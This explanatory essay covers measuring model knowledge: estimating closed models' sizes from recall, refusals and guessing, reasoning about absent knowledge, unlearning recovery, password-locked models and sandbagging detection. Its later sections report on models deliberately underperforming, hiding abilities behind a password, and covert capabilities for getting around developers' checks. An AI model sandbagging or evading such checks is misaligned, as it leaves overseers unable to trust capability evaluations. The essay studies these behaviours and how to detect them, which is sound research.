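People sometimes use recall accuracy to infer more about a model than which facts it knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) uses it to estimate how many weights a model has, which developers of closed models often keep secret. The probes are ordinary questions, not classifiers that read hidden states.

The method starts from the fact that information takes up space. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 is one of about 500 possibilities. Recording which one takes about 9 bits, because nine yes-or-no choices can distinguish 2⁹, or 512, possibilities. Someone who knows everything else about a university still cannot calculate the year, so the model has to store it. Earlier experiments suggest that language models store between about 2 and 4 bits of factual knowledge per weight. This gives a lower bound:

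number of weights ≥ bits of stored facts ÷ bits stored per weight

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model that stored a billion such years would need at least 2.5 billion weights.

The bound alone is of little practical use, because a model that answered 1,400 such questions correctly would need only about 3,500 weights to store the answers. A tighter bound would require knowing how many facts the model stores in total, which nobody knows. Li therefore calibrates by comparing scores on the same questions for models whose size is public.

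There are 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The easiest are ones that a model with half a billion weights can answer, and the hardest are ones that six reference models all got wrong. Many of the hard questions ask when an institution was founded, or ask for a computer scientist's field and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author. Li removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions and tested 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of size:

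accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(number of weights) + constant

Models with ten times as many weights score about 16 percentage points higher on recall accuracy, on average. The fitted line accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910).

Li estimates a closed model's size by finding the number of weights that matches its score on the line. GPT-5.5 got 82.6% without reasoning, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion weights, and Claude Fable 5 got 80.5%, which corresponds to about 3.5 trillion. The 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in each direction, so for GPT-5.5 it runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Even this interval may be too narrow, because only two of the points used to fit the line are above a trillion weights.

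The estimates are also sensitive to scoring. An earlier version of the paper penalised wrong answers and estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion weights. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026, *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*) found that the code reset negative scores in any tier to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This had raised the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often. They also judged 9.4% of the questions ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. They did not consider their own figure reliable either, and Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. Their checks still showed that recall generally increases with size.

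### Why a shared shortfall cancels out

The calibration works even if models recall only part of what they store. Suppose every model recalls 80% of its stored facts. A model that stores 75% of the facts on the test then scores 60%. Open-weight models that store 75% also score 60%, so the calibration line still gives the right size. The same is true if recall improves steadily with size.

The high R² is therefore evidence that open-weight models of similar size usually get similar scores, but not that models recall most of what they store. The size estimate for a closed model is wrong when it recalls a different share of its stored facts than they do. For example, a model that stores 75% of the facts scores 60% if it recalls 80% of what it stores, but 45% if it recalls only 60%. At the lower score, the fitted line underestimates its size by a factor of almost nine.

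Reasoning mode causes errors of this kind. Turning it on does not change a model's weights. Across 30 pairs of results, it raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average, but individual results varied widely. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points, enough to make its estimated size 12 times larger, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points, enough to reduce its estimated size to about a fifth. Li attributes the losses mostly to models declining to answer more often when they reason.

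### Refusals

Refusal rates differ too much between models to cancel out when their scores are compared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's questions, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In the fifth tier, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one declined 85%. Based on the calibration line, the 21.5-point difference in scores would imply that the newer model is less than a twentieth the size of the older one.

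Li thinks refusals account for most of the difference, provided that Sonnet 4 knows at least as much as its predecessor, but notes that nobody can measure this directly. The fifth-tier figures are not enough to tell whether Li is right, because each tier counts for only a seventh of the score. Even if Sonnet 4 had correctly answered all the extra questions it declined there, it would have gained only 10 points. The rest of the difference must come from other tiers, where the model may have declined questions or lacked the facts.

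Two features of the method make the problem worse. Li calibrated the line without the open-weight models that refused most often, so it describes models that usually answer. The questions about computer scientists, which make up half of the fifth tier, also include an instruction to say so if the model does not know the person. An instruction like Epoch AI's would probably reduce the differences between models, but it would also produce more lucky guesses.

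Li says the size estimates are lower bounds when a model often refuses to answer. Such estimates are probably too low, but the case for treating them as lower bounds is weaker than the storage argument, because the calibration line can also overestimate a model's size. It puts Nemotron-70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, at about 490 billion. It also underestimates Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion weights, at about 18 billion, perhaps because of refusals.

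### Right answers without stored facts

A model can also score higher than the share of facts it stores, because it guesses some answers correctly. Suppose models A and B each guess 10% of their missing answers correctly. This adds half a percentage point to A's score but two points to B's, because B is missing four times as many facts. Guessing therefore tends to make models seem closer in how much they store than they are.

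Li's scoring can give some credit for guessing. A model gets half credit for naming a computer scientist's field without naming any of their work. A model that always answered "computer security" would earn that half credit on 62 of the 345 researcher questions. In the hardest tier, where the leading models score between 22% and 28%, Li attributes part of the score to lucky or partly informed guesses.

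A model can also work out the answers to some questions instead of recalling them. SimpleQA Verified includes a question about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, the actress Ellen Terry, which a model can calculate from their dates of birth. Another question, about the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, accepts any answer from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so a model that had stored only that the castle gets a little over two million visitors a year could answer correctly.

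Leaked questions are harder to correct for, because they can raise one model's score without changing the others. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on the questions in SimpleQA Verified. Cheng and colleagues keep half of their questions private, so a model that had memorised the public half should score noticeably lower on the private half.

### When recall is a poor guide

In many tasks, a model can look up what it does not recall. Another part of FACTS gives models a search engine and asks 1,884 questions, most of which require several steps. GPT-5 mini got only 16.0% on the closed-book questions but 67.9% on the search questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 63.2% and 63.9%. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.24.

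This comparison understates how much recall matters. GPT-5 mini's closed-book score was low largely because it declined two-thirds of the questions, and with search it declined fewer than a quarter. The search questions may also be unfair to some Gemini models, because Cheng and colleagues removed questions that Gemini models of the time could answer. Still, anyone choosing a model for web research would learn more from the scores with search than from the closed-book scores.

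Tasks that combine facts also require more than recalling each one. Cheng and colleagues made some questions harder by describing a person instead of naming them, such as by asking where Yoko Ono's spouse was born instead of where John Lennon was born. A model that can recall Lennon's birthplace may still fail if it does not identify him as Ono's spouse. Gemini models available when the researchers wrote these questions got 30% right without search and only 38% with it, so access to the facts was not the only obstacle.

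Recall and reasoning ability can also change at different rates. Li compared models of different ages, adjusting for size. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month, while recall on Li's own questions showed no clear improvement. Some of the rise may come from training on similar problems or on leaked questions. But if most of it reflects real improvement, a model released in 2026 can be much better at science problems than a model of the same size from 2024, even though it recalls no more facts.

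## Can a failed test show that knowledge is absent?

If a model names the Boardwalk in reply to a plain question, it has probably stored the fact, because the answer is hard to guess. If it names another venue, it may lack the fact or may have failed to recall it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as possessing a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. A reasonable prompt for translating single French words could tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but could not include a French–English dictionary. By this definition, one successful prompt is enough to show that a capability is present, but showing that it is absent would require ruling out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of.

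Developers still have to judge whether a model lacks some knowledge or ability. They may release a model because they believe it cannot do something dangerous, or claim that they have removed dangerous knowledge from it.

### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them get around Anthropic's checks for bad behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges, as one limitation of its argument, that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

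METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems, published an assessment of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe.

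Such limits are hard to establish by testing. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, a model covered by the risk report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set an upper bound. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The results roughly fitted the trend from earlier models, and Anthropic had shared a little more evidence.

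For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR drew on much more of Anthropic's private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A conclusion that rests on limited ability also needs to be rechecked for each new model, which may not have the same limits.

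These assessments test complex abilities, which a model can have to different degrees. A failure is easier to interpret when the test is for a single fact, which a model has either stored or not.

### What one wrong answer proves

Suppose a model fails to recall 30% of the facts it has stored. When it has not stored a fact, it answers wrongly 98% of the time and guesses correctly the other 2%. The probability that the model has stored a fact, given that it answered wrongly, depends on the prior probability, which is how likely it was before the test that the model had stored the fact.

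If the prior is 95%, the model has stored 950 of every 1,000 such facts. It gets 30% of those wrong, or 285, and 98% of the other 50, or 49. Of its 334 wrong answers, 285 are therefore about stored facts, which is 85%. If the prior is 50%, it gets 150 stored facts and 490 unstored ones wrong, so only 23% of the wrong answers are about stored facts. The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is

chance of storage after a wrong answer = p × m ÷ (p × m + (1 − p) × u)

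where p is the prior, m is the share of stored facts that the model gets wrong, and u is the share of unstored facts that it gets wrong.

For a fact from the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article, the encoding rates that Calderon and colleagues found support a prior of about 95% that a leading model has encoded it. A wrong answer is then much more likely to be a recall failure than a sign that the fact is missing. A prior of 50% might suit an obscure fact from a specialist manual. For a step in a dangerous procedure, outsiders usually have little basis for choosing a prior, so two people can reasonably start from different ones and draw opposite conclusions from the same wrong answer.

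Information about a model's training can therefore matter more than another test question. If a developer has kept a topic out of the training data so carefully that the prior probability that the model has stored the answer is only 5%, one wrong response lowers it to under 2%.

The value of m matters too. If a test is so hard that the model gets 90% of its stored facts wrong, a wrong answer lowers the probability that the model has stored the fact only from 95% to 94.6%. A tester who makes questions harder to guess may also make the facts harder to recall, and a wrong answer is then weaker evidence that the model lacks the fact.

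### Asking again

Several wrong answers are better evidence that the fact is absent than one, if each question gives the model an independent chance to recall it. Under the same assumptions, the chance that the model has stored the fact falls from 85% after one wrong answer to 64% after two and 5% after five.

The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, which is often unrealistic. Suppose instead that a fifth of the stored facts are blocked, meaning the model never produces them when asked directly, perhaps because it always gives a better-known answer. It gets the other four-fifths wrong 12.5% of the time. The overall failure rate for stored facts is still 30%, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, but repeating the question now has a very different effect. The table gives the chance that the model has stored the fact.

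| Wrong answers in a row | Prior 95%, independent failures | Prior 95%, a fifth blocked | Prior 50%, independent failures | Prior 50%, a fifth blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 64% | 81% | 9% | 18% |
| 5 | 5% | 81% | 0.3% | 18% |

The second question rules out most cases in which the model stored the fact but failed by chance. After that, nearly all the stored facts still in question are blocked, and asking again cannot distinguish them from facts the model never stored. A tester who assumed that the failures were independent would report a 5% chance that the fact was stored, when the true figure was 81%.

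A different kind of test can give much stronger evidence that a fact is absent. Suppose the tester supplies the passage that the fact comes from, and the model then fails on only 10% of blocked facts but 90% of unstored ones. If it fails this test after five wrong answers to direct questions, the chance that the fact is stored drops from 81% to 32%. Letting the model reason before it answers might also help, as long as the reasoning removes the obstacle and doesn't run into it again.

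Testers can also ask about many facts. Under the first set of assumptions, a model that had stored half the facts on a 100-question test would get about 36 answers right, 35 by recall and one by guessing. A score of 2 would be practically impossible. Ambiguous wordings and better-known rival answers vary from fact to fact, so they could hardly hide 50 facts at once.

A cause that affects every question could make a model score badly on a whole test even though it has the knowledge. A model trained to refuse questions on a topic will score badly however much knowledge it has stored. Deliberate underperformance can have the same effect, as can training meant to remove the knowledge. These causes matter most when the subject is dangerous, because somebody may then have a reason to lower the score.

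### Has unlearning removed the facts?

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested three main methods. One trains the model to give lower probabilities to texts that contain the unwanted facts, while still training it to predict other text. Another, called RMU, disturbs the hidden states in some layers when a prompt is about a harmful subject and is meant to preserve them for other prompts. The third trains the model on wrong answers. Any of these could lower a test score without removing the facts from the weights.

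Deeb and Roger set a strict standard for removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. A method has removed that information only if the final weights would have been no different, apart from random variation, had the right answer been 1949. In the notation of information theory,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where θ stands for the original weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, and Y for the right answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so a value of zero means that the new weights reveal nothing about the answer.

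Checking this directly would require training many models on different facts. Deeb and Roger therefore looked for knowledge that an attacker could recover. They applied unlearning to a whole set of facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. One set paired major twentieth-century events with the years they happened. For each set, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157.

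The split distinguishes recovering knowledge from teaching it. Learning the years of 628 events does not teach the model the years of unrelated events. If the retrained model gets those years right more often than by guessing, the information must already have been in its weights. Retraining has undone whatever stopped the model from using it. The unlearning had affected all the facts together, so undoing it for some also undid it for others.

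Earlier researchers often retrained models on the same facts they then tested, and measured how quickly the models relearned them. People relearn forgotten word pairs faster than new ones, so fast relearning is some evidence that a trace remains. But Deeb and Roger point out that nobody knows how fast a model would relearn facts that were completely gone. An unlearning method could also slow retraining without removing any knowledge. If the facts used for retraining and testing are separate, a researcher can retrain the model for longer without teaching it the answers to the test.

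They reported a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with multiple-choice questions might improve any model's score. For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods, if the unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Most of the knowledge was therefore still in the model after unlearning but hard to reach.

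The 88% recovery rate can include correct guesses, so it is not the share of facts recovered. Suppose the original model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly and the unlearned model answers 70.4% correctly, which gives a recovery rate of 88%. Guessing alone would give 25%. The unlearned model therefore scores 45.4 percentage points above guessing, compared with 55 for the original, a recovery of about 83%. A model that had lost every fact would still have a recovery rate of 31% by guessing.

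The result also depends on the facts being independent. This is a reasonable assumption for the years of unrelated events, but less certain for the questions about dangerous subjects, which Deeb and Roger took from an existing test after filtering out questions that overlapped. To ensure independence, they made up people with random birth years, taught these to the model, and then applied unlearning. But their results suggest that facts taught this late are easier to remove than facts from the original training, so the test that best ensures independence may overstate how well an unlearning method works.

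A failed probe is no better proof that knowledge is absent than a wrong answer is. Deeb and Roger note that probes get low accuracy on models treated with RMU, even though cleverly written prompts can still extract the harmful information from them.

Deeb and Roger published these results in 2024, and newer methods may remove more knowledge. A low recovery rate after retraining on hundreds of related facts would be good evidence that they do, because retraining is a much more thorough test than asking the question again. Some other attack might still recover the knowledge.

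### Models with a known hidden ability

When retraining fails to bring knowledge back, a tester needs to know how often retraining fails even when the knowledge is there. This is hard to measure in ordinary models because nobody knows what knowledge they have but don't use. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models with a hidden ability that they could measure.

The researchers trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. One model with 7 billion weights wrote good code with the password, but without it gave poor answers like those of a model with 1 billion weights. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small amount of data. They knew the model's score with the password, so they could measure how much of the ability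 fine-tuning had failed to recover.

On tasks that required long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A model cannot learn to program from one piece of code, so it must already have had the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because a single letter carries much less information than a whole answer about how the model should perform.

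Training on one easily recognised type of problem could also restore performance on other types, and even abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password. When the researchers had only poor examples but could tell good answers from bad ones, they rewarded the model for good answers. This usually recovered most of the ability, as long as the poor examples were good enough to start from.

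The method failed in two situations. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model surpassed that model but did not regain its full performance, however many examples it was given. When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, the locked model remained far below its full performance even with good reference answers. Greenblatt and colleagues think it could not imitate those answers well. Examples written by the strong version of the model closed the gap, but a tester looking for an unknown ability would not have them.

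Such experiments estimate m in the earlier calculation, the chance that a test misses knowledge the model has. If fine-tuning missed only 5% of what a model had stored, one failed attempt would lower a 95% prior that the knowledge is present to 49%, compared with 85% for a test that misses 30%. But an estimate from password-locked models may not apply to other models, because the password-locked models' abilities were hidden by a single learned habit of performing badly, which one good example could undo.

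Recall of a forgotten fact may be blocked by something specific to that fact. If a stronger link to Manchester Academy blocks recall of the Boardwalk, an example of a correct answer about another band does not weaken that link.

Good examples may also be impossible to get, because if an ability goes beyond what people can do, no person could write the demonstrations testers would need to recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues expect fine-tuning to be unreliable for such abilities, which are the ones a developer would most want to rule out.

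### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also score badly because it is giving worse answers than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer might train a model to do this so that it passes a safety test, or a model might do it to reach a goal of its own. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that tests based on outputs alone could not reliably tell underperforming models from honest ones.

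A score far below chance would still reveal underperformance. On 100 questions with two options each, someone who guesses gets 50 right on average. The standard deviation, or how far scores typically vary, is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. A score of 35 is three standard deviations below the average, and a guesser would do that badly or worse only about once in 570 attempts. A person needs information about which answers are right to get so many wrong.

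The score also gives a rough idea of how much the person knew. Suppose they deliberately avoid the right answer to k questions and guess the rest. Their expected score is (100 − k) ÷ 2, so a score of 35 suggests that they knew roughly 30 of the answers.

Clinical psychologists use this argument to detect people who fake memory problems. It is convincing when the score is very low, but such scores are rare even among people who fake. Someone who wants to seem ignorant can answer at random and score about 50, as a person who knows nothing would.

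A very low score also does not prove an intention to deceive. When Villuri and colleagues' 4B model had to answer with arbitrary letters, it almost always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones, though nobody had told it to do badly. Its scores contained information about the right answers, but it mapped that information to the letters the wrong way round. Low scores can also come from a person who has consistently learned the wrong answers, or from a set of questions in which the most attractive option is usually wrong.

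### Small models told to do badly

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested whether language models score below chance when told to underperform. Three small models, with between 3.8 and 8 billion weights, answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so guessing would give 10%. Under this instruction, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject gave a score significantly below 10%, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

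When told to do badly, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini still gave the same answers as under ordinary instructions to between 61% and 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama-3-8B did change its answers, but mainly by choosing E and F, which made up 58% of its responses, whether or not those options were right. On physics questions whose right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points.

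When Cacioli instead told the models to choose the option they thought least likely to be right, Qwen and Phi scored about 6% and 5% on average across the four subjects. Their scores were lowest in economics (2.4% and 3.0%) and highest in law (12.0% and 8.4%). So these two models could use what they knew to avoid right answers, but they did not do so when told to underperform. Llama never scored below 10% under either instruction.

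Ten options also make the pattern hard to detect. On 500 questions, a guesser gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 6.7, so a score three standard deviations below average is about 30. A model that avoided every answer it knew and guessed on the other questions would have to know 200 of the 500 answers for its expected score to fall that low. With two options per question, it would have to know only 67 for its expected score to be three standard deviations below average. In physics and law, the models' ordinary scores were only between 26% and 34%. If they knew some answers and guessed the others, they knew at most 27% of them, so even if they had avoided every answer they knew, they would usually have got more than 30 right.

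That weakness does not explain the main result, since no score even fell below 10% when models were told to underperform. But it makes a two-option test a better way to look for the pattern in other models. Cacioli also notes that leading models may behave differently, because they follow instructions more closely and are more likely to recognise that they are being tested.

Llama's preference for E and F suggests another sign of underperformance, a change in which letters a model chooses. Testers would need the model's honest answers for comparison, because models favour some letters even under ordinary instructions. Phi chose J for 19% of its answers under ordinary instructions and for 29% when told to underperform. A tester who suspects that a model underperforms in every test has no honest answers to compare with.
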